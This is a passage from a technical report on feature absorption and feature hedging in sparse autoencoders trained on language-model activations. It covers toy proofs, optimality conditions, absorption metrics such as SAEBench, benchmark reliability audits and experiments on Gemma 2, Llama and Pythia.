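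In the run with 95% co-occurrence, the absorption is milder. With δ = 0.33, the family gives the observed values of 0.67 and 1.05 when both features are present. When the child appears without the parent, its latent fires at 0.95, a little below the predicted 1.05, and still writes about 0.3 of the parent direction. So a strong statistical association can be enough for absorption, and such associations are far more common than strict logical relations like the one between a word and its first letter.

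Partial absorption is easy to miss because recall measures only whether a latent fires, so values of 0.22 and 1.00 count the same. A latent can have perfect recall for a concept and still activate too weakly on every input where a more specific latent is active.

### Whether the best dictionary absorbs

The toy runs show that training can end in absorption, but not that absorption is optimal, which is the gap Shi and colleagues identified in the proof.

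A short argument, worked out for this report, closes the gap for the proof's own three activations. If all decoders have unit length and no latent is negative, the sum of the latent values (their L1 norm) can't be smaller than the length of the reconstruction. The L1 norm is therefore at least 1 for an exact reconstruction of f1 and at least √2 for f1 + f2. Full absorption reaches both minimums because it has one latent pointing along each activation. So no dictionary of any size that reconstructs exactly without a decoder bias has a lower L1 norm than the fully absorbed one. The argument fails once other features can be active at the same time, because the possible combinations soon outnumber the latents.

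*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) treats the problem more generally. Dorrell keeps the L1 penalty and the unit-length decoders but drops the encoder, so the latent values on each input can be whatever minimises the loss. Dorrell then derives a condition that every local optimum (a solution that no small change can improve) must satisfy.

For two latents, the condition requires the negative of the cosine between their decoders to lie within the range of values latent 2 takes when latent 1 is off. These values are shifted and scaled so that latent 2's average is 0 and "off" is −1. If latent 2 is a child of latent 1, it is always off when latent 1 is off, so the range contains only −1 and the cosine must be exactly 1. A faithful parent–child pair therefore isn't even a local optimum unless the two decoders point in the same direction.

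The family of solutions from the proof shows why. Let the two feature directions have cosine c, and move away from the ideal solution by a small δ. The parent's latent fires less by δ. The child's latent has to fire more by about cδ, because its decoder was longer by about that amount before it was rescaled. The net saving is about (1 − c)δ, which is positive for any c below 1, so the result holds without the original proof's assumption that the directions are orthogonal.

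Splitting and absorption both remove the instability by turning overlapping categories into mutually exclusive ones. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one piece is "everything not covered by the other pieces". On this view, latent 1 in the *short* example represents "words in S that have no latent of their own".

Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sparse latent's average value is so low that a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the SAE on text unlike its training data, such as French Wikipedia or code, and they tended to involve one latent firing only when another did. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule out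 the faithful pair but can't guarantee that training ends in absorption.

Absorption may not require a sparsity penalty. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse reconstruction error alone and prove that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, so training can get stuck there even when a better solution exists. Their analysis approximates the loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature. It's unclear how well this approximation describes a child like *short*, which never occurs without its parent.

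### When the SAE can afford both latents

The L1 results don't carry over directly to TopK and BatchTopK SAEs because these have no sparsity penalty. Using fewer than k latents doesn't lower their loss, but absorption can still help them by freeing a place for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE and twelve orthogonal features. Ten fired independently with probability 0.15. The other two were a parent, which fired with probability 0.4, and a child, which fired with probability 0.6 whenever the parent did. With k = 2, the SAE learned a clear absorption pattern. The researchers attribute this to absorption allowing better reconstruction at a given k.

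The choice of k probably matters a lot here. The firing rates add up to an average of 2.14 active features per input, so a faithful dictionary would slightly exceed the limit of 2. Full absorption of the child removes 0.24 active latents per input, which lowers the average to 1.90 and meets the limit. The experiment therefore shows that absorption occurs when k is too small for the faithful solution, but it doesn't test what happens when k is large enough.

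In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) study the case where the budget k is large enough to allow for every active feature. In their model, features come in families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active at a time. They prove that if the dictionary is large enough and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, then, at least in the more common families, the parent and both children each have a latent that fires on nearly the right inputs, so the parent's latent has no large gap.

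The proof also relies on an assumption about strengths. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, the activation can be rewritten for any δ:

a f1 + b f2 = (a − δb) f1 + b (f2 + δf1)

The right-hand side is the absorbed solution, where the parent's latent has the value a − δb. In the model of Chanin and colleagues both strengths are 1, so this value never goes below zero. Peng and colleagues let the child be stronger than the parent. If the parent can be arbitrarily weak relative to the child, then for any positive δ some inputs would need a negative value, which the SAE can't produce. A negative δ is still possible. It would make the parent's latent fire more strongly when the child is present and put a negative amount of f1 in the child's decoder. The decoders would then differ from the true features, but each latent would still fire on the right inputs.

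The budget is probably the more important difference between the two results. With an L1 penalty, a small positive δ would lower the total loss even under these varied strengths, because inputs with a very weak parent are rare and the errors on them are small. With a sufficient fixed budget, a positive δ would cause the same errors without reducing any penalty.

Peng and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For one of them, they tracked the latent that best detected the prefix "a". In the SAE with 512 latents, it fired on 96% of the "ab" cases and 88% of the "ap" cases. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% and 34%. The wider SAE had separate latents for "ab" and "ap", and their decoders contained about 0.35 of the "a" direction and about 0.85 of the direction for their own prefix. The researchers used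 decoder directions from their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. Absorption should produce both the missed firings in the encoder and the mixed directions in the decoder.

At still larger widths, detection of "a" recovered. But the SAEs with up to 4,096 latents had k = 32, while the two widest had k = 128. When the researchers trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128 too, the dip in detection disappeared. They conclude that this kind of splitting may come mainly from setting k too low.

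This is the best evidence that absorption is avoidable, but it comes from embedding models, and the recovery of one prefix doesn't show that every parent recovers. It doesn't contradict Dorrell, whose result concerns the L1 penalty. To avoid absorption, a TopK SAE would probably need a k large enough for all the features active on an input, and nobody knows how many there are in a language model.

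### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

Absorption shows up in the SAE's weights. In the family of solutions from the proof, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder is 1/√(1 + δ²) for both latents. It is 1 in the ideal solution (δ = 0) and 0.71 under full absorption (δ = 1). An SAE with tied weights can't represent the absorbed pair, because tying fixes this cosine at 1.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives a similar pattern from the reconstruction loss. At convergence, the parent's encoder is roughly its own decoder minus a multiple of the child's decoder, and the child's encoder is nearly orthogonal to the parent's decoder. The absorbed pair has both properties, since e_1 = f1 − δf2 and e_2 · d_1 = 0.

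A correct pair of latents can have them too. Suppose superposition makes the true directions of two features overlap, and the SAE's decoders match those directions exactly. To measure one feature without picking up the other, each encoder has to be orthogonal to the other latent's decoder, so it tilts away from its own decoder. The absorbed pair has the same geometry, but its decoders overlap because the child's decoder includes some of f1. Zhang and colleagues measured a median encoder–decoder cosine of 0.94 for a set of latents in Pythia-160m. The formula above would give that value for δ = 0.36, but a modest overlap between correctly represented features would also produce it.

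The SAE's weights alone are therefore not enough to distinguish an absorbed parent direction from an overlap that was already in the model. Doing so requires a reference from outside the SAE, such as a linear probe.

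## Detecting and measuring absorption in language models

The first letter of a word is a convenient concept for measuring absorption because the labels are exact and need no manual annotation, and Gemma 2 2B names the first letter reliably even for long tokens. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on spelling prompts that list a few words with their first letters and then end with a new word and a colon. The model's next token should be that word's first letter, so the researchers can also measure how an edit at the new word changes the model's answer.

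### The missing letter in "short"

In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score for the concept is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and a person reading its strongest examples would label it a "short" latent.

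The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times this cosine, so latent 1085 adds about as much "starts with S" to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other words.

Chanin and colleagues then used ablation to check whether the model relies on this contribution. They measured the logit of the correct letter (the model's score for that token before conversion to probabilities) minus the mean logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 reduces the odds of S relative to a typical other letter by a factor of about 400.

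Next they projected the probe direction out of the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. This time it removed everything that latent 1085 writes except its "starts with S" part, and the large effect disappeared. The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, so that part makes up about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length. This small component, which is missing from the latent's label, therefore accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling.

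This is strong evidence for one word in one SAE. To find out how common such cases are, the researchers needed a test they could run on thousands of tokens.

### Precision and recall across Gemma Scope

For each letter and each SAE, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder direction best matched the letter probe. Choosing the latent with a 1-sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the letter probe's F1 score.

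Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The mean F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25. No single L0 was best for every letter, because rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

The low recall of the sparse SAEs could come from absorption, but only where another latent supplies the missing direction.

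### Counting absorbed tokens

The metric of Chanin and colleagues checks for this in five steps:

1. Train a probe for each letter and keep the test tokens that it correctly identifies as starting with that letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents with the F1-jump test, so that a split into uppercase and lowercase L doesn't count as absorption.
3. Collect the tokens from step 1 on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200 of these, draw 200 at random.
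4. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest harmful effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens from step 1.

Step 4 uses integrated gradients because running the model once for every latent and token would take too long. A gradient measures how the answer responds to a small change in a latent. Integrated gradients average this response at points between zero and the latent's actual value, then multiply the average by that value. This approximates the effect of a full ablation for all the latents at once.

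Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents fire on 850 of them. If 90 of the other 150 pass step 5, the absorption rate is 9%. The main latents' recall on these tokens is 85%, so absorption explains 9 of the 15 missing percentage points. In the remaining 60 cases, several latents may share the missing direction, or no latent may contain it.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well as 1.0. They also tried comparing the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. For layers 0–3, the two methods gave results with nearly the same shape, but averaging gave slightly lower rates.

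Passing the cosine threshold of 0.025 is weak evidence by itself. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, and roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the threshold. Chanin and colleagues use it mainly to filter latents before the slower ablation step. Most of the absorbing latents they found had cosines of 0.05–0.15.

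### What the metric misses

The metric counts a token only if none of the main latents fire, so it misses partial absorption, in which the parent's latent still fires weakly. It also requires one absorbing latent to lead the others by a set margin, so it doesn't count a token where two latents each supply half of the missing direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore consider their rates conservative.

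The dominance requirement may also bias comparisons between SAEs. When more latents are active, more of them can each supply part of a missing direction, so a single latent is less likely to dominate. Measured absorption could then be lower at a high L0 even if the parent's latent missed just as many tokens.

In Gemma 2 2B, the metric stops working after layer 17. Around layer 18, attention copies information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model will give its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has little effect because the information has already been copied. SAEs for later layers may still have absorption, but the metric can't detect it.

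The method also needs a task that the model can answer with a single token, which is harder to arrange for concepts such as deception or bias than for spelling. *HiPACE* uses families of related words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, instead of spelling. Zhang and colleagues chose their metrics on one set of families, tested them on unseen families and used random groups of words as a control. They found that parent and child directions had comparable effects on the model, which would be a problem for a metric that requires one dominant latent. However, they looked for child latents that collapse into a shared direction, so they didn't measure how often a parent's latent fails to activate.

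### The SAEBench score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a calculation on the activations. Chanin and colleagues had outlined similar changes in an appendix. The SAEBench score works at every layer and allows for partial absorption and several absorbers.

Let p be the probe direction at unit length. For each token, the score uses three quantities:

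- T = x · p is the amount of the probe direction in the whole activation.
- M is the sum of z_j(d_j · p) over the letter's main latents.
- A is the same sum over the absorbing latents.

If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is less than T, the token's score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus this average, so higher published numbers mean less absorption.

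The table applies both metrics to five invented tokens. For the original metric, we assume that a latent's ablation effect is proportional to its contribution along p.

| Case | T | M | A | SAEBench score | Counted by the original metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent supplies everything | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Main latent silent, one absorber | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Main latent weak, one absorber | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0.78 | No |
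| Main latent silent, two equal absorbers | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Main latent nearly sufficient, small overlaps elsewhere | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | No |

The average SAEBench score is 0.58. This score averages how much of the SAE's representation of the letter comes from outside the main latents. The original absorption rate, which is 0.20, instead measures the share of tokens with one clear absorber.

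The last row shows a weakness of the newer score. The formula has optional settings for a minimum cosine similarity, a minimum total contribution and a maximum number of absorbers, but all three are off by default, so every active latent outside the main group counts as an absorber if its contribution along p is positive. Suppose ten unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each and another ten contribute −0.1 each, all by chance. Their contributions cancel, but the formula counts only the positive ones, which gives A = 1 and a score of 0.10.

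The score also doesn't test whether the model uses the direction that the other latents write. It's better suited to comparing SAEs trained on the same activations than to showing that a particular latent has absorbed a concept. Chanin and colleagues point out that the original requirement, that the main latent not activate at all, may be more appropriate for measuring how reliable that latent is as a yes-or-no classifier.

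### Rates by sparsity, width and model

Using their original metric, Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in layers 0–17 and saw no obvious pattern by layer. The letters with the most absorption varied widely from one SAE to another.

They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and also trained TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption appeared in all three groups, so it isn't specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. They wanted to show that absorption occurs in these designs and trained too few SAEs to rank them.

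Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. On Gemma, absorption again decreased at higher L0. Since their score counts shared absorption, the dominance requirement can't be the only reason for this trend. Chance overlaps can't easily explain it either, because their combined effect should grow as more latents become active.

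Absorption also got worse with width in every SAE design, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn dictionaries of several sizes at once. The patterns on Pythia-160M differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like spelling less robustly, which would also make the probe a less reliable reference.

The largest model in the evaluation is Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents at layers 9, 20 and 31. Absorption also increased with SAE width in this model. Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so these results are limited evidence about SAEs for frontier models.

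*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The results for five of these SAEs show how large the effects of width and L0 can be. Here, a "parent" is a main latent for a letter, and a "child" is a more specific latent associated with it.

| SAE | Absorption by a probe criterion | Tokens on which only a child fires | Chance that the parent fires when a child does | Precision of the parent |
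|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents, L0 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 160 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 640 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65k latents, L0 187 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

At an L0 of 40, increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 raised the absorption rate from 4% to 41%. Raising L0 to 160 in the wider SAE lowered the rate to 3%. This fits the earlier finding in text-embedding models that a larger k can remove the dip in a parent's detection rate.

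The SAE with an L0 of 640 had no measurable absorption, but its letter latents were nearly useless as classifiers. On average, a letter's parent latent fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine different letters. A latent that fires on almost everything rarely misses tokens with its own letter, so there are few cases where another latent could absorb the feature. A low absorption rate is therefore a good sign only if the latent's precision is also high.

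### How reliable are the benchmarks?

A benchmark can rank SAEs incorrectly if its scores are noisy or if they measure something other than quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the SAEBench metrics for these problems. It leaves out the absorption score because that score measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the audit doesn't show whether absorption measurements are reliable.

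Chanin tested the other metrics in three ways. The first was to run each metric five times on the same SAE, with different random seeds, to measure its noise. The second was to score SAEs repeatedly during training to see whether the metric improved as they learned and whether it could distinguish between different SAEs. The third was to train SAEs on synthetic data with known features and compare some of the scores with the ground truth.

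Two metrics based on ablation did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) automates the earlier repair of the profession classifier. It ablates the latents most associated with an unwanted concept, such as gender, and measures how much a classifier improves. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents for one class, such as dentists, and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the probes for other classes.

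When Chanin ablated 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. On the synthetic data, SCR was also negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were ablated. TPP was particularly noisy when fewer latents were ablated. With 50, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable.

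The most reliable metric was the accuracy of sparse probes on 113 datasets. With one latent per probe, a difference of 0.004 in accuracy was enough to tell two autoencoders apart. But even this metric did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

Karvonen and colleagues had suggested that splitting or absorption might explain why SCR scores fell in wider SAEs. The audit makes those scores weak evidence that absorption harms edits. It also gives reason for caution about small differences in absorption scores, since repeated runs might not rank the SAEs in the same order. A gap of one or two percentage points between similar SAEs is more worrying in this respect than a gap as large as that between 3% and 41%.

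### Do absorbing latents represent child concepts?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that most absorption in language models involves two concepts that overlap without either containing the other. This differs from the explanation in the previous section, which traced absorption to a hierarchy of parent and child concepts.

One method represents each latent by the set of tokens on which it fires, drawn from about 169,000 tokens in the first-letter task. Latent A lies below latent B if B fires on most of A's tokens; the cut-off is usually 70%. Two latents are incomparable if neither lies below the other. A latent counts as absorbing if it carries a letter's direction in place of the parent latents on at least three test tokens.

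Of the 36 SAEs, 31 had absorbing latents, 7,067 in total. None of these latents lay below its parent latent, and all but one (99.99%) were incomparable with their parents.

The figure is weak evidence against the hierarchy account, because that account predicts almost the same result. In a clean dictionary, the "starts with S" latent fires whenever the "short" latent does, so "short" lies below it. After full absorption, the parent no longer fires on *short*. The two latents then fire on separate sets of tokens and are incomparable, even though their concepts are still parent and child. Under the 70% rule, a latent stays below its parent only if it absorbs the letter on at most 30% of its tokens.

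A better test compares the absorbing latents with the letter itself. If they represented child concepts, nearly all their tokens would start with that letter. In the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, about half did not, which is evidence that many absorbing latents do not cleanly represent child concepts.

In the TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the parent latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with the letter. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbed 306. Latent 2108 responds to the letter sequence "st", so it fires on "stasis" and "STOR" but also on "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S.

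Other absorbing latents represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". The translations may share a letter in some languages but not in all.

Absorption doesn't need a strict hierarchy, as the toy run with 95% co-occurrence showed, but the hierarchy is much looser for the "st" latent. In the simple family from the proof, the best amount of absorption for these proportions would be only about 0.64λ with an L1 penalty. But a TopK SAE has no λ, and its limit on active latents creates a different kind of pressure.

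The encoder values show this competition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined TopK SAEs with k = 20 on tokens where a child latent fired and its parent didn't. The parent's encoder value was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder had detected something relevant, but TopK set the parent to zero because 20 other latents had larger values. In SAEs with k of 80 or more, the parent's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so keeping a few more latents active in the same SAE would not restore it. The lower absorption at high L0 comes from SAEs trained with that setting, which have different weights.

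These findings extend the hierarchy account more than they refute it. Hierarchy causes absorption in the toy experiments, and the "short" latent is a nearly pure child. But a search limited to logical parent–child pairs would miss latents like the one for "st". The comparison is also between latents and human labels, and neither has to match the features the model uses. The model could have a feature for "starts with st", a true child of "starts with S", and the SAE could have merged it with a feature for "st" elsewhere in a word.

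The human label for the parent may not fit well either. The latent that best covered a letter matched it closely in only 5% of 936 SAE-letter pairs. Most often, it fired on nearly all tokens starting with the letter and on many others with the letter near the start, often in second position. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". An absorption rate therefore measures gaps relative to a human-chosen concept that the SAE may represent only approximately.

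### Missed tokens that nothing absorbs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also compared absorption with recall. Across SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that the parent missed correlated with the absorption rate at only 0.15. When they counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, the correlation rose to 0.95. To count, that latent had to fire on at least five times as many tokens with that letter as expected, and it could not lie below the parent.

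The high correlation arises partly because both quantities count missed tokens on which another latent fires, so it doesn't show that overlap rather than hierarchy causes absorption. The low correlation is more informative because it shows that recall is a poor substitute for an absorption metric. Some sparse ReLU SAEs, for example, had no latent for a letter, so they missed many tokens without any absorption.

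The model can also represent the letter weakly. The parent latent for M missed 243 Indonesian verb forms that the probe classified correctly, but other latents absorbed the letter in only 6 of them. Overall, absorption accounted for 19% of the tokens missed by the latents matched to letters. The share was 50–71% in TopK SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80.

Even where absorption is common, it is spread across many latents. In the TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had around 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Finding the latent that absorbs "short" therefore does very little to repair the parent latent's overall recall.

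Similar gaps seem to occur outside spelling. Word lists such as weekdays and months often had their own latents, but 60% of pairs of a list and its broader group, such as weekdays and time, were not nested, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups. Without a probe for each group, we can't say how many of these cases are absorption.

### Searching without labels

All of these measurements require a labelled concept, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the probe is less essential. They counted a token starting with a given letter as absorbed if a child latent fired on it and no parent latent did. Across TopK SAEs, the share of tokens absorbed had a correlation of 0.975 with their probe criterion. The correlation was 0.993 when they also chose the parent latents without a probe, by comparing the latents' average values on tokens that do and don't start with the letter. The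 method still requires labels for which tokens start with the letter, and it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

One could search for absorption without labels by looking for the toy model's pattern, in which two latents have overlapping decoders and fire together less often than expected.

Suppose one latent fires on 5% of tokens and another on 0.01%. If they were independent, they would fire together about 50 times in 10 million tokens, so finding no joint firings would be strong evidence that they exclude each other. If both fired on 0.01% of tokens, the expected number would be only 0.1, and finding none would be almost no evidence of exclusion. The test therefore works best when at least one latent is common.

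It would also flag many pairs that aren't a parent and an absorbing child. Latents for uppercase and lowercase L have similar decoders and never fire together, but they come from ordinary feature splitting. Latents for "short" and "small" can't fire on the same word, and if both have absorbed "starts with S", their decoders overlap too. A large difference in how often two latents fire makes a parent–child relationship more plausible but doesn't prove it.

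The more serious problem is that absorbed pairs in real SAEs often fire together. In the SAE with a 41% absorption rate, the parent still fired 41% of the times a child did. That is probably far more often than chance, since a parent latent for one letter fires on only a small share of tokens. A search for pairs that never fire together would find the extreme cases and miss many others.

Comparing SAEs with different L0 could catch some of these. At an L0 of 160, the parent fired 91% of the times a child did. Two latents that usually fire together in a denser SAE but often fire separately in a sparser one would be a good candidate for absorption. The researcher would first have to match latents between the two SAEs, which is unreliable when the sparser SAE has changed their decoder directions. Candidates would still need the kind of test that Chanin and colleagues applied to "short", with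 a probe to identify the missing direction and an ablation to show that the model uses it.

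## Feature hedging: correlated features mixed into one latent

Absorption needs a dictionary with a latent for both the general and the specific feature. A narrower dictionary may have no latent for one of them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that a missing feature often distorts the latents for other features. If the missing feature is correlated with one that has a latent, that latent takes in part of the missing feature's direction, in both its encoder and its decoder. They call this feature hedging.

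They trace hedging to the reconstruction error in a dictionary with too few latents, whereas the absorption proof relies on the sparsity penalty. Squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones of the same total size. An SAE can therefore lower its error more by using one latent to reconstruct two features badly than by reconstructing one exactly and missing the other.

### One latent for two features

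The smallest case has a single latent. The paper plots loss curves for this case, and the derivation below, which was done for this report, gives the best latent exactly.

Take the same parent and child as in the absorption proof, so that the activation is f1 with probability p10, f1 + f2 with probability p11, and otherwise zero. The latent has no biases and tied weights, so one unit vector d is both its encoder and its decoder direction. When d · x is positive, the reconstruction is (d · x)d, and the squared error is

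‖x − (d · x)d‖² = ‖x‖² − (d · x)²

The first term doesn't depend on d, so the best d maximises the average of (d · x)². That average equals dᵀMd, where the second-moment matrix M is the average of xxᵀ. The unit vector that maximises it is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. In the coordinates f1 and f2, the rows of M are (p10 + p11, p11) and (p11, p11).

With p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05, the rows of the matrix are (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05). Its largest eigenvalue is 0.262, and the corresponding eigenvector is proportional to f1 + 0.236 f2. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities, and the latent's cosine similarity with f2 was about a quarter of its similarity with f1. This ratio is close to 0.236 even though their SAE had biases and untied weights, which suggests that neither matters much in this case.

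| Direction of the latent | Squared error on f1 | Squared error on f1 + f2 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| f1 + 0.236 f2 | 0.053 | 0.553 | 0.038 |
| f1 + f2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 |

A small tilt ε from f1 towards f2 lowers the error on f1 + f2 by about 2ε and raises the error on f1 by only about ε². Some tilt therefore lowers the average error if the two features occur together, however rarely.

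An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. Since f2 occurs only with f1, a latent that also responds to f2 fires on the same inputs as before. Its activations rise slightly, but in this example mixing still lowers the total loss for every λ below 2. Once λ exceeds about 1, the loss is even lower if the latent never fires, so no useful penalty gives a clean f1.

Chanin and colleagues also plotted their loss curves for two other sets of probabilities, with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1. The minimum always lay between f1 and f1 + f2. When the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, the eigenvector is f1 + 0.30 f2. Swapping these percentages changes it to f1 + 0.85 f2. The more often the child accompanies the parent, the closer the latent gets to an equal mix of the two features.

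### Four toy cases and the decoder bias

The derivation wrongly predicts mixing even for independent features. If f1 fires on 25% of inputs and f2 independently on 20%, so they fire together on 5%, the top eigenvector is f1 + 0.62 f2. But when Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on independent features with these probabilities, its latent matched f1 and contained no f2.

The difference is the decoder bias, which the derivation left out. Suppose the encoder is perfect, so that the latent fires at a fixed value when f1 is present and is off otherwise. Least squares then gives the best bias and the best contribution of the latent (again worked out here):

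b_dec = P(f2 | no f1) f2

z d = f1 + [P(f2 | f1) − P(f2 | no f1)] f2

The bias supplies the average amount of f2 on inputs without f1, and the latent supplies the change in that average when f1 appears. If the features are independent, the average does not change. The table compares the formula with the paper's four cases, all with f1 firing on 25% of inputs.

| Relation | P(f2 given f1) | P(f2 given no f1) | f2 in the latent, by the formula | f2 in the trained latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
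|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of f1 | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive at a low penalty | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative | No |

In the independent case, the trained bias was 0.2 f2, matching the formula. The SAE adds a fifth of f2 to every reconstruction, whether or not f2 is present. Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as a latent for a feature that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature. The bias consistently included components of features that had no latent.

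The formula also explains the negative component in the anti-correlated case. The bias writes 0.2 f2 on every input, but the correct average when f1 is present is only 0.1 f2. The latent for f1 therefore has to write −0.1 f2 each time it fires. An L1 penalty does not prevent this, because a negative component in the encoder never makes a latent fire more.

A penalty can reduce hedging when the correlation is positive but not hierarchical. In this case f2 sometimes occurs alone, so a latent that responds to it fires on up to 32.5% of inputs instead of 25%. Chanin and colleagues saw hedging with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none with 0.1, an exception they added in an April 2025 update to an earlier post on the work. The formula doesn't fully account for this result, because it predicts that the best decoder should still contain about a tenth as much f2 as f1 even if the encoder ignores f2.

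Correlation alone isn't enough for hedging. With two latents rather than one, the SAE recovered both directions whether the features were positively correlated or anti-correlated, even with the coefficient at 0.001. For a hierarchical pair, the extra latent leads to absorption instead.

### Measuring hedging by adding latents

Since a language model's true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained SAE and observe how the old ones change. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part when a new latent learns the feature.

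Their measure, hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with N new latents, where N is usually 64.
2. Train both versions on the same further text, so that extra training affects both.
3. For each old latent i, subtract its unit-length decoder direction in the unextended SAE from the one in the extended SAE. Call the difference δ_i.
4. Measure the length of δ_i's projection onto the space spanned by the new decoder directions.
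5. Subtract the length of its projection onto the space spanned by N random directions.
6. Average the result over all the old latents.

The test for hedging uses decoders because full absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged, so a new child latent absorbing its parent can't explain a change in that decoder.

In the hierarchical example, scaling the latent f1 + 0.236 f2 to unit length gives 0.97 f1 + 0.23 f2. If a new latent learns f2 and the old one returns to f1, then δ has length 0.23 and lies almost entirely along the new direction. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of a vector's length, or 0.04 here, so this latent would contribute about 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19 to the average.

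Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with Llama 3.2 1B as a check. The SAEs were trained on 250 million tokens before the extension and another 250 million after it. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging degree fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. It was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer.

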